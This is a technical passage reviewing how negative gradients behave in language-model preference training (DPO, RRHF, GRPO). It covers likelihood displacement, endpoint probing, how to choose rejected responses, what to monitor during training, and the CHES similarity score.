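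The gap between the two responses can widen without the preferred response becoming more probable. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the preferred response ends up more probable with a negative gradient than without one if the inner product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities, averaged over the data, is zero or negative. In the blue-sky example, the inner product for the gold answer and the fluent wrong answer is −0.24, so lowering one raises the other. In a real model, two similar responses can easily have a positive inner product, because they depend on the same parameters in the same way. Lowering the probability of the rejected response then lowers that of the preferred one too. This is one cause of likelihood displacement, which can be harmless or serious.

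DPO lowered the probability of both responses on AlpacaFarm, but on UltraFeedback it raised that of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one. Tajwar and colleagues think this is because UltraFeedback pairs often come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the two responses differ more in meaning. That fits the condition on the gradients, but the UltraFeedback experiment also used a much larger model, Mistral 7B rather than Pythia, and the comparison can't separate the two possible causes. In a toy task, they also found that preferred responses gained probability when there were few prompts, but that with more prompts both preferred and rejected responses lost probability while responses outside the dataset gained it.

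### When a negative gradient beats copying

Tajwar and colleagues built three tasks in which the true reward depended only on the length of a reply, and used them to compare DPO with SFT on the preferred responses. The results are part of the evidence that copying can be good enough when the best responses are already probable.

| Best length | Preference data | Probable at the start? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
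| As short as possible | Similar to the model's own replies | No | DPO much better |
| The dataset's average | Similar to the model's own replies | Yes | About equal |
| As short as possible | Mostly cut to very short replies | No | DPO much better |

DPO also gained more reward than SFT on both real preference datasets. A reward model scored the responses in those datasets, so this evidence is less direct than that from the length tasks, where the true reward was known.

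DPO differs from SFT in several ways, so comparing the two doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the negative gradient. A smaller experiment by Tajwar and colleagues isolates it better. The task was to produce a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, with a known reward. Best-sampled fine-tuning did worse than IPO, the relative of DPO with a fixed target, but adding a term that lowered the probability of the worse sequences closed the gap. This held whether the best sequences were probable or improbable at the start. In the probable case, though, the best method without a negative gradient was already close to IPO. With one-token responses, best-sampled fine-tuning beat IPO in the probable case. The blue-sky example also has one-token responses, which is a good reason not to read much into its percentages.

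These conditions don't fit well with the idea that a negative gradient helps by moving probability to responses that are already likely. If the best responses are improbable at the start, very little of the freed probability should reach them, yet DPO had its largest advantage in these conditions. The contrast between preferred and rejected replies seems a better explanation for the length tasks. The preferred reply is consistently shorter, so subtracting the rejected reply's gradient from the preferred reply's isolates length, and the change extends to other replies because they depend on the same parameters.

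Redistribution may matter more later in training, once good responses have become fairly probable. Tajwar and colleagues describe negative gradients as *mode-seeking*, meaning that they quickly concentrate probability on a few high-reward responses. Ren and Sutherland warn about the same concentration, but it helps if the most probable response is good. SFT is *mode-covering* because it tries to raise the probability of every good response in its data, which spreads its effect more thinly.

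In the length tasks where the best replies started out improbable, DPO also benefited from on-policy sampling, converging faster and reaching a better result than it did on fixed data. Where the best replies were already probable, all the methods performed about equally.

### Measuring the two parts of DPO separately

Tracking probabilities during DPO shows only the combined effect of raising one response and lowering another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate these effects with a method they call endpoint probing. They finish training a model, give it prompts it hasn't trained on, and keep its replies as "endpoints". Then they use checkpoints saved during training to check whether each part of the loss was pushing the model towards or away from those replies.

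Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ for the SFT loss on the endpoints and $\theta_t$ for the parameters at checkpoint $t$. The score for a loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the inner product of two gradients:

$$\delta(\mathcal{L};\theta_t)=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

A positive score means a small gradient step on $\mathcal{L}$ would make the endpoints more probable. DPO's gradient is the sum of a positive part, which raises the probability of preferred responses, and a negative part, which lowers the probability of rejected ones. The scores of the two parts therefore add up to the score of the whole loss.

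The score describes a hypothetical plain gradient step. Wang and colleagues checked it against the exact effect of such steps and found an almost perfect correlation. But they trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update and carries over momentum from earlier steps, so the real update could have pointed in a different direction. A score close to zero can have the wrong sign, and the signs could change between checkpoints. The endpoints are whatever the final model writes, so a step towards them isn't necessarily an improvement.

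Wang and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Throughout training, the full loss pushed each model towards its final replies. This is close to guaranteed, since training presumably made those replies more probable, so the separate effects of the loss's positive and negative parts are more informative. For Pythia's replies to held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the positive part accounted for most of the push and the negative part had no clear effect.

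For prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which cover similar requests but come from a different source, the positive part pushed towards the endpoints early in training and the negative part pushed away from them. Later, the two swapped roles in both models. In Qwen, the switch came between steps 120 and 150, and it also appeared when Wang and colleagues used randomly sampled replies as endpoints instead of the most probable ones. They suggest that the negative part, late in training, may help DPO generalise to new kinds of prompt.

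### Is the opposing part a useful restraint?

A part of the loss that pushes away from the endpoints may interfere with training, or it may act as regularisation by stopping the other part from going too far. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each part during the period when it pushed away. In one test they trained without the negative part early on, and in another they continued from a late DPO checkpoint without the positive part. Both changes lowered the win rate, which they took as evidence of useful regularisation.

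The removal tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because Wang and colleagues didn't strengthen the part that was left. The model was therefore losing a restraint and also learning from fewer pushes. Their own improved version of DPO points the same way. It gradually shifts the weight from the positive part to the negative one:

$$\mathcal{L}=2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+}+2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-},$$

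where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training and a constant value of ½ gives ordinary DPO. For Qwen, the schedule they chose uses only the positive part until step 100 and only the negative part from step 200.

The removal tests did nearly the same thing, dropping the negative part up to step 120 and the positive part from step 180, but they made results worse, whereas the schedule improved them. One obvious difference is the factor of 2. Another is that Wang and colleagues chose the schedule's checkpoint on validation data, so the chosen model may not have gone through much of the negative-only phase.

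On AlpacaEval, with GPT-5.5 as judge, Qwen trained with ordinary DPO beat the SFT model in 72.1% of comparisons, and several alternative schedules raised this to between 83.6% and 87.9%. For Llama 3 8B, the win rate was 67.1% with ordinary DPO and 69.5% to 77.5% with the alternative schedules. These win rates are not corrected for length, so longer replies may account for some of the difference. If the gains hold up, the balance between raising and lowering response probabilities is worth tuning over the course of training, in addition to $\beta$.

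### Negative gradients as exploration

PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also raise the probability of some outputs and lower that of others, but they sample fresh responses during training. GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt, then pushes the response's probability up if its reward is above the average and down if it is below.

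In these methods, the positive part pushed towards the final replies throughout, and the negative part always pushed away from them. In PPO the two nearly cancelled, although neither gradient was small. GRPO showed the same opposition in function calling, a simulated retail service task and mathematics. The combined score fluctuated in the first two and stayed positive in mathematics.

Wang and colleagues interpret the negative part here as sustaining exploration, because lowering the probability of responses that turned out badly makes the model more likely to sample others. This is plausible, but making the final replies less likely doesn't necessarily lead the model to better ones, and the score doesn't measure how varied the samples are.

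Their attempts to improve these methods by adjusting the negative part are inconclusive. The best setting strengthened the negative part in the retail task and weakened it by 10% in mathematics. For function calling, the chosen schedule periodically weakened it by at most 0.1%. A change that small is unlikely to produce a real improvement, so the higher score there is probably due more to chance or to the search over settings.

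In a single run with Qwen, Wang and colleagues applied DPO to new pairs sampled from the current model before every update, with a reward model choosing the better response. The positive and negative parts switched roles much as they had with fixed pairs, so on-policy sampling alone doesn't explain why PPO and GRPO differ from DPO. The form of the loss, or the kind of feedback behind it, seems to have more influence on what a negative gradient does.

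## Choosing which responses to reject

The effect of a negative gradient depends on which response it targets. A developer therefore has to decide where the rejected responses should come from, how bad they should be, how similar they should be to the preferred ones, how many to use per prompt, and how certain it must be that they are worse. Nearly all experiments on these choices use DPO, so the results may not carry over to RRHF.

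### Common ways to build a pair

One method is to sample two responses from the model and have a judge rank them. Because both come from the same model, they differ little in style, and the model can already produce the preferred one. But neither response is likely to use a method that is new to the model, the two are often about equally good, and the trained model picks up the judge's biases. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first labelled pairs by the size of the model that generated each response, then had GPT-4o relabel them. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave replies about 200 characters longer, probably because chatbot judges tend to favour longer responses.

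Pairing a gold answer with the model's own sample as the rejected response requires no judge, and the gold answer can teach the model something new. The weakness is that this method assumes the gold answer is better. If the model already gets a prompt right 80% of the time, training will mostly lower the probability of correct answers unless somebody checks the samples first.

A developer can also pair a strong model's answer with a weaker model's. This takes almost no labeling work, and the same dataset can be used to train several models. But the two responses may differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

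### Learning the source instead of the quality

When one source writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that separates the two sources also predicts the label. The habit might be a stock opening, frequent bullet points or a typical length. The loss falls whether the model learns the habit or what makes an answer good.

DPO can also exaggerate such a habit. Suppose that the preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Pan and colleagues show that the model with the lowest DPO loss is then

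$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so if a response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones, its reference probability is multiplied by $2^{10}=1{,}024$ before rescaling, regardless of why it is more common. Actual training stops well before probabilities change this much.

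Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 per response before training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When both responses had three headings, DPO barely changed the average, which was 6.1 after training.

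The preferred source can also be worse than the rejected one in some respects, and the model may learn those weaknesses too. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They suspect the cause is that the larger Qwen model is itself easier to jailbreak, since it scored 57.6 and the smaller one 71.1. The prompts may also have contributed, because training on a dataset built from much stronger models' answers to the same prompts lowered the score to 79.1.

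*More is Less* (2025) compares different sources of pairs for safety training, including pairs that set GPT-4o's answers against the trained model's own. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that pairs from several models can teach superficial shortcuts.

### How much the quality of each response matters

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model that has had SFT but no preference training, and used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. Each prompt had five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

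| Quality of the varied response | Preferred fixed at best, rejected varied | Rejected fixed at worst, preferred varied |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Best | – | 36.5% |

Raising the preferred response from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected response from high to worst added only 2.9. The choice of responses mattered much less for school mathematics, where every version scored between 78.6% and 80.8%.

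A better preferred response also widens the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues ran a test that kept the preferred responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Narrowing the average gap in reward score from 3.54 to 1.92 lowered the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset raised the win rate by 0.8 points. Better preferred responses with a similar gap raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points.

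They also tested their theoretical result that DPO with freshly sampled rejected responses is nearly the same as SFT. DPO reached 37.6% and SFT on the same preferred responses reached 35.8%. On a smaller dataset, DPO reached 19.0% and SFT reached 18.7%.

This is because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples. In the blue-sky example, negative steps on all four responses, each weighted by its probability, cancel exactly. While DPO's weights are roughly equal, rejecting unfiltered samples therefore adds almost no training signal, and nearly all of it comes from the preferred responses. If a checker keeps only the wrong samples for rejection, the steps no longer cancel, and they move probability towards the correct answers.

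Even so, a reward score doesn't capture everything that matters about a rejected response. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy by adding rejected responses from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a bigger gain than they got from varying the rejected responses' quality. With poor preferred responses, the same change added only 1.9 points. But with good preferred responses, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

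### Pairs in which both responses are weak

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the preferred responses largely limits how good the trained model can become. Geng and colleagues found that a model can surpass the quality of the preferred responses it is trained on. They used the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. The preferred responses came from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which averaged 57.5, and the rejected ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which averaged 45.8. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0.

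Training can help even when the preferred responses are clearly worse than the model's own. Training the model to prefer the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 0.5-billion-parameter one still raised the average to 59.3. In a separate test with weak responses from older models, SFT on the preferred responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

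Geng and colleagues prove that this can work for a simple linear classifier. Two teachers label the examples, and training moves the student towards the more accurate teacher's labels and away from the less accurate teacher's. The difference between the teachers points partly towards the truth, even if the student is already better than both. It also contains errors that the teachers don't share, but these do harm only if they line up with the student's errors, which is unlikely when there are many dimensions.

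Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen2.5 models in all 21 possible combinations, always preferring the larger model's answer, to find out how large the difference in quality has to be. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Improving the preferred responses also stopped helping much once they were about as good as the trained model's own. Two combinations made the model worse, those in which answers from the 72-billion-parameter model were preferred to answers from the 32-billion or 14-billion one. The probability of both responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect the model was learning to avoid behaviour better than its own.

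The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks. In Geng and colleagues' results, AlpacaEval 2 scores also varied widely, from 15.8 to 36.1 across the three weak datasets. Even training on Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs, in which a low-quality answer was preferred to the worst one, doubled the starting model's win rate. So a clear difference in quality is useful even between poor answers, and improving the preferred answers continues to help on some benchmarks after it stops raising the average.

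Pan and colleagues' theory also leaves out the parameters that responses share, which let a model go beyond its data. It ignores them in proving that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the pairs. Without shared parameters, a model trained on responses with two and three headings could never have learned to write 81 headings.

### Which model should write the rejected responses

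The trained model's own mistakes seem the obvious choice for rejected responses, since these are the mistakes it needs to stop making. Cai and colleagues tested this on programming problems with Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, varying only the source of the rejected responses. They trained each model with SFT on about 76,000 correct GPT-4o solutions, then with DPO on another 24,248 problems. The preferred response was always a correct GPT-4o solution, and the rejected one always failed at least one unit test.

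The table gives the percentage of sampled solutions that passed the tests on 5,000 new problems, with four samples per problem. The ranges cover all the smaller Qwen2.5 models that supplied rejected responses.

| Trained model | More SFT, no rejected responses | Smaller models' errors | Errors from the model before SFT | Errors from the model after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 57.4–58.5 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
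| 14B | 60.9 | 61.6–62.6 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 64.7–65.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 66.7–67.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 |

Rejected responses from every smaller model worked better than the trained model's own. Sampling them took an estimated 0.9% to 50.1% of the compute needed to sample from the original model of the same size as the trained one. For models below 72 billion parameters, training against the model's own errors was worse than continuing SFT on the preferred responses.

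The advantage shrinks under other measures. When the 72-billion model always took its most probable next token, it scored 68.1% to 68.6% after training on smaller models' errors and 68.3% after training on its own pre-SFT errors. The 14-billion model solved 73.1% to 74.0% of problems at least once in four attempts after training on smaller models' errors, and 73.7% after training on its own post-SFT errors. Training on smaller models' errors therefore seems to make sampled solutions more reliable without greatly increasing the range of problems the model can solve. The results in mathematics are mostly similar but less consistent, especially for the 72-billion model.

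Cai and colleagues then altered the rejected responses to find out what made them useful. When the rejected responses were gibberish of the same length, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 60.9% accuracy, no better than with continued SFT. Wrong solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 62.6%. Moving those solutions to different problems still gave 62.0%, so more than half of the gain over gibberish didn't depend on mistakes specific to the problem. Scrambling the order of the code tokens as well gave about 61.7%. Cai and colleagues attribute the gain that doesn't depend on the problem to the structure of code. But a model that had only learned not to write like the smaller model could give similar results. Learning this would be more useful if the smaller model's habits cause bugs than if they are only a matter of style.

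Their other explanation is that the trained model's own errors are often near misses to which the reference model assigns high probability, so they may provide little contrast with the preferred solution in DPO. To test this, they sampled eight wrong solutions per problem from each source and chose among them by their length-normalised score under the reference model. Favouring less likely errors gave better results for every source. With errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it gave 63.1%, against 61.9% when favouring more likely ones.

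But this doesn't explain why the model's own errors are worse. Less likely errors selected from the original 14-billion model had an average log-probability of −0.363 per token, the same as the 3-billion model's unselected errors. Accuracy was 59.9% with the 14-billion model's errors and 62.9% with the 3-billion model's. The larger model's errors may share more with its correct solutions, so lowering their probability also suppresses things it does well.

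These results are consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of rejected responses matters relatively little, since Cai and colleagues never changed the preferred responses and found effects of only a few points. Pan and colleagues also found that adding 10% on-policy data helped in a chat task, but this doesn't imply that all the rejected responses should come from the trained model. Cai and colleagues did replace the whole set, but in a task with checkable answers.

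### How many rejected responses per prompt

DPO can use several rejected responses to a prompt by pairing each of them with the same gold answer. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, using a method called SELF-CONTRAST. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, sampled 32 or 64 responses per prompt, removed those most similar to the gold answer and used up to 16 of the rest as rejected responses. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, after training on the Nectar dataset. For the Helpful and Harmless data, it gives the win rate against the gold answers, as judged by a reward model.

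| Rejected responses per prompt | MT-Bench, Nectar | Win rate, Helpful and Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| One from the dataset | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| One own sample, unfiltered | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| One own sample, filtered | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Eight own samples, filtered | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Sixteen own samples, filtered | 7.41 | 85.5% |

Liu and colleagues argue that good answers to a prompt resemble each other while bad ones vary, so averaging over more bad answers makes each update less noisy. Suppose the gradients from rejected responses have twice the standard deviation of those from preferred ones, and the two are uncorrelated. By their formula, an update from one gold answer and eight rejected samples is then as noisy as an update from 3.3 ordinary pairs. Adding more rejected samples can't reduce the noise below that of five pairs, because the noise from the single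 gold answer remains.

This fits the small gain from eight samples to sixteen on Nectar. But each extra rejected response adds a pair containing the gold answer, so some of the improvement may come from training longer on gold answers. Generating and processing more samples also takes more compute.

Liu and colleagues credit part of their success to using the model's own responses, which seems to contradict Cai and colleagues. The table only weakly supports Liu and colleagues' claim. A single unfiltered sample from the model did worse than the dataset's rejected response on both measures, and filtering turned this into a lead of only 0.06 points on MT-Bench.

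### Similarity and certainty

A rejected response that closely resembles the preferred one can isolate a single mistake, but it is also more likely to be correct, and training against it is more likely to lower the probability of the preferred response too. A very different response is more likely to be wrong, but the model may already be unlikely to produce it. Liu and colleagues found that keeping only the samples least similar to the gold answer made the labels more accurate, but that a very strict similarity cutoff made the trained model worse.

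Training can work even when some preference labels are wrong. Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's answer as better in every pair, which matched GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of pairs. Training on these labels gave an average score of 63.4, compared with 62.9 for GPT-4o's labels. Scattered errors can partly cancel over thousands of pairs if the preferred responses are better on average, but systematic errors don't, such as when a checker rejects every correct answer written in an unusual format. Checking rejected responses also matters more when they come from a model that is usually right, since a larger share of its unchecked samples will be good answers.

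### One prompt and four candidates

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, and the preferred response is `max(xs)`. Cai and colleagues use this problem to illustrate DPO with a simplified model that has two adjustable tendencies: choosing the maximum over the minimum, and returning zero when every number is negative. The table shows the relative size of the first DPO update to each tendency for four rejected responses. The fourth response is not in their example and was added here.

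| Rejected response | Choosing the maximum | Returning zero for negative lists |
|---|---|---|
| `min(xs)` | +2 | 0 |
| `max(0, max(xs))` | 0 | −1 |
| Text unrelated to the task | +1 | 0 |
| `sorted(xs)[-1]` | 0 | 0 |

Rejecting `min(xs)` teaches the model to choose the maximum. This update is large but of little use if the model almost never confuses the minimum with the maximum.

`max(0, max(xs))` gives the right answer unless all the numbers are negative. Both it and the preferred response take the maximum, so that part cancels and the update targets only the unwanted zero. If the model makes this mistake, this response is the most useful of the four to reject.

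If the rejected response is unrelated text, the model learns only from the preferred response, much as in SFT. It becomes more likely to choose the maximum but learns nothing about the errors it might make.

`sorted(xs)[-1]` correctly returns the largest item in a list. If it is rejected in favor of another correct answer, the model can learn only the difference in wording. It becomes less likely to sort the list, and perhaps less likely to use sorting in other problems where that would be the right approach.

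## Detecting and repairing damage from rejected responses

A preference loss depends on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can improve while both become less likely. A developer therefore has to monitor other measures as well as the loss.

### What to record during training

The most useful quantities to log are the average sequence log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, recorded separately, because a growing gap between them can look like success even when the preferred responses are becoming less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data. The gap grew by 14.45, but the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90, making a typical preferred response about 150,000 times less likely than before. The log-probability of the rejected responses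 fell by 26.35 and that of unrelated responses by 27.55. Only the model's most probable tokens became more likely, which is the squeezing effect.

| Preferred | Rejected | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Training is working as intended |
| Rises | Rises by less | The model is mostly learning what the two responses share |
| Falls | Falls by more | Likelihood displacement, so check which responses have gained |
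| Falls | Rises | Something is wrong, possibly swapped labels |

The same measurements on held-out pairs show whether a change extends beyond the training data.

Ranking accuracy is also worth recording, but it needs a measure of answer quality beside it, because the two can move in opposite directions.

Perplexity on held-out good answers rises when the model is losing the ability to write them. It can also rise because the model has adopted a different but equally good style, so an increase is a reason to look at the outputs and doesn't prove damage.

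Average response length is easy to record and often explains a puzzling win rate. The share of responses that reach the token limit is also worth recording, since a sudden jump often means the model has started repeating itself.

None of these numbers replaces reading the model's responses. It helps to generate responses to the same few dozen prompts at every checkpoint, run a checker on them if one exists, and read some of them.

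### Better ranking and worse answers

An experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues shows most clearly that a model's ability to rank responses can diverge from its ability to answer. To correct the poor ranking they had found after SFT, they took 1,000 GSM8K training problems and sampled eight solutions to each. ChatGPT compared every solution with the reference and rated it out of 10, taking off a point for each wrong step. They ranked the solutions by the average of three such ratings.

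The table shows the results of adding different rank losses to SFT for LLaMA-7B. Ranking accuracy and perplexity are calculated on newly sampled solutions to the training problems, using only the correct solutions for perplexity.

| Training | Test accuracy | Ranking accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 20.82% | 68.72% | 1.60 |
| RRHF | 7.51% | 87.44% | 1.80 |
| RRHF, gradient blocked | 25.53% | 79.89% | 1.35 |
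| PRO | 18.73% | 86.58% | 2.34 |
| PRO, gradient blocked | 25.82% | 80.34% | 1.45 |
| Their own loss, unconstrained | 7.03% | 88.89% | 7.81 |
| Their own loss, with a boundary | 26.08% | 81.36% | 1.37 |

(PRO, or preference ranking optimisation, is a rank loss that pushes harder on pairs with a larger difference in rating.)

RRHF made the model much better at distinguishing good solutions from bad ones, but its accuracy fell by almost two thirds. Accuracy also fell sharply for the other three models tested. Average accuracy across all four was 24.83% with SFT and 10.00% with RRHF.

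Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to constantly pushing down the scores of worse responses, the same objection they raised to RRHF. A fine-tuned model wrote the rejected solutions, so lowering their scores also made much good text less likely.

Perplexity is a per-token measure, so a small rise from 1.60 to 1.80 is consistent with such a large loss of accuracy. For a 100-token solution, the rise corresponds to a fall of about 12 in total log-probability, which makes the complete solution over 100,000 times less likely. Perplexity was also a poor indicator of the severity of the damage, since PRO had a higher perplexity than RRHF but lost only about two points of accuracy.

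The problem was obvious in the generated text. A model trained with the researchers' own unconstrained loss was asked how much money a girl could make by selling muffins made of melted crayons. It began with confused arithmetic, then repeated the same fragment of division over and over.

Reducing the weight on the rank loss improved accuracy, but not to the level of SFT alone. Accuracy was 11.79% at a weight of 0.5 and 18.75% at 0.1.

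### Blocking the push on worse solutions

The repair called "gradient blocked" in the table keeps the RRHF loss but treats the worse response's score as a constant during the update:

$$\sum_{r_i>r_j}\max\big(0,\;\operatorname{const}(s_j)-s_i\big).$$

If the gradient through the worse response in each pair is blocked, training can reduce the ranking loss only by making the better response more likely. When the model ranks three responses in reverse order, ordinary RRHF gives the best, middle and worst responses net pushes of +2, 0 and −2. With the gradient blocked, the pushes are +2, +1 and 0. The worst response may still lose probability through the softmax or shared parameters, but the loss no longer lowers it directly.

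This makes the method a selective form of SFT. It trains the model to imitate a response whenever a worse one scores higher, and uses the worse response only to decide when to stop. This is probably why its result is so close to that of best-sampled fine-tuning, which reached 25.09% without any rank loss. The difference of 0.44 points is well within the variation between runs, so although blocking the gradient repaired the damage, there is no evidence here that the worse solutions helped.

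The gradient needs to be blocked for every worse response. Wang and colleagues tested their own loss with the gradient blocked only for the lowest-rated responses, reasoning that the others would be kept from falling too far because the loss also pushes them above still worse ones. Accuracy was 12.57%, compared with 25.68% when they blocked the gradient for every worse response.

Their preferred repair, the boundary constraint, lets training lower a wrong solution up to a point. In the version for correct and incorrect solutions, let $s_p$ be the score of a correct solution, $s_n$ that of an incorrect one and $s_{\min}$ the lowest score among the correct ones. The loss is

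$$\log\Big\{1+\sum_{p,n}\big[e^{s_n-s_p}+e^{T-s_n}\big]\Big\},\qquad T=2(s_{\min}-\beta)-s_p.$$

The first exponential pushes the incorrect solution's score down and the second pushes it up. They balance when $s_n=s_{\min}-\beta$. (This $\beta$ is a distance between scores, unrelated to DPO's $\beta$.) If the lowest correct solution scores −0.50 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the boundary is −0.55, so the loss pushes an incorrect solution at −0.40 down and one at −0.70 up. This boundary limits how large the better response's lead should become, whereas BRIO's margin sets a minimum lead.

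A ranked version of this loss beat best-sampled fine-tuning on all four models by 0.76 to 0.99 points, but this gain is about as large as the variation between runs. The ranked version adds another setting to tune. Accuracy rose and then fell as $\beta$ increased, and setting the boundary too low brings back the original problem.

### How far the collapse applies to RRHF itself

In the original RRHF experiments on chat replies, training didn't collapse, and both ranking accuracy and reward improved. The two setups differ in several ways, any of which could matter.

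Wang and colleagues' setup differs from the original most obviously in its task, which is mathematics rather than chat. A chat reply can change a good deal and remain useful, whereas one bad step ruins a mathematics solution. They also ranked eight responses per prompt instead of six, which gives up to 28 pairs instead of 15. They describe adding the rank loss to SFT on the reference solution, while the original uses the highest-rated response for SFT.

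The balance between the rank loss and the SFT loss may be the biggest difference. Both papers' formulas sum the SFT loss over tokens, which should make it easily strong enough to keep the rank loss from destroying the model. The collapse would be much less surprising if the program averaged the SFT loss instead, because with eight candidates the rank loss can push any one solution with a strength of up to 7, compared with 1 for an averaged SFT term. The averaging is a guess based on the size of the damage.

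The experiment therefore shows that a zero-margin rank loss can do great harm when the rejected responses are mostly good text, but not that RRHF usually does. Wang and colleagues argue that DPO has the same weakness, but they didn't run DPO.

### When preferred responses lose probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies the corresponding problem in DPO, which it calls likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls while the preference loss improves. The displacement is *benign* if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

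To see how simple a setup can still lower the probability of the preferred response, researchers trained models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with preferred and rejected responses of one token each. The table gives the preferred token's average probability at the start of training and at its lowest point, over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred | Notable tokens that gained |
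|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |

In the first row, the preferred token's probability fell almost to zero, but the displacement was harmless because other spellings of the same word became more likely. In the third row, a model trained to say "No" became more likely to say "Yes".

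Earlier explanations for displacement were limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets and the initial round of SFT. None of these is necessary for it, since displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token responses, and in models without the initial SFT.

### How preferring "No" can promote "Yes"

To compute its logits, a model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called an unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, so a token is likely if its unembedding points in roughly the same direction as the hidden embedding.

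A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning. Other tokens gain probability according to how closely their unembeddings align with that direction.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Each token has two numbers, the first for how negative it is and the second for how ordinary it is. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which means less negative and more ordinary. "Yes" fits that description better than "No".

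| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | −1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| "Never" | −3 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| "Yes" | +3 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The log-probability of "No" has pulled a further 2 ahead of that of "Never", so the DPO loss has improved. The model now usually says "Yes". (The example keeps the unembeddings fixed, whereas real training changes them too, and real embeddings have thousands of dimensions.)

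### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. A model produces one for each token of a response, based on the text before that token. Write $H^+$ for the sum of these embeddings over the preferred response and $H^-$ for the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score is

$$\text{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^--\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. Two identical responses score zero. The score can exceed zero if the rejected response is longer, because almost all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback) and extra tokens add to $H^-$. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version to filter data, since the basic score would favour pairs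 with long preferred responses.

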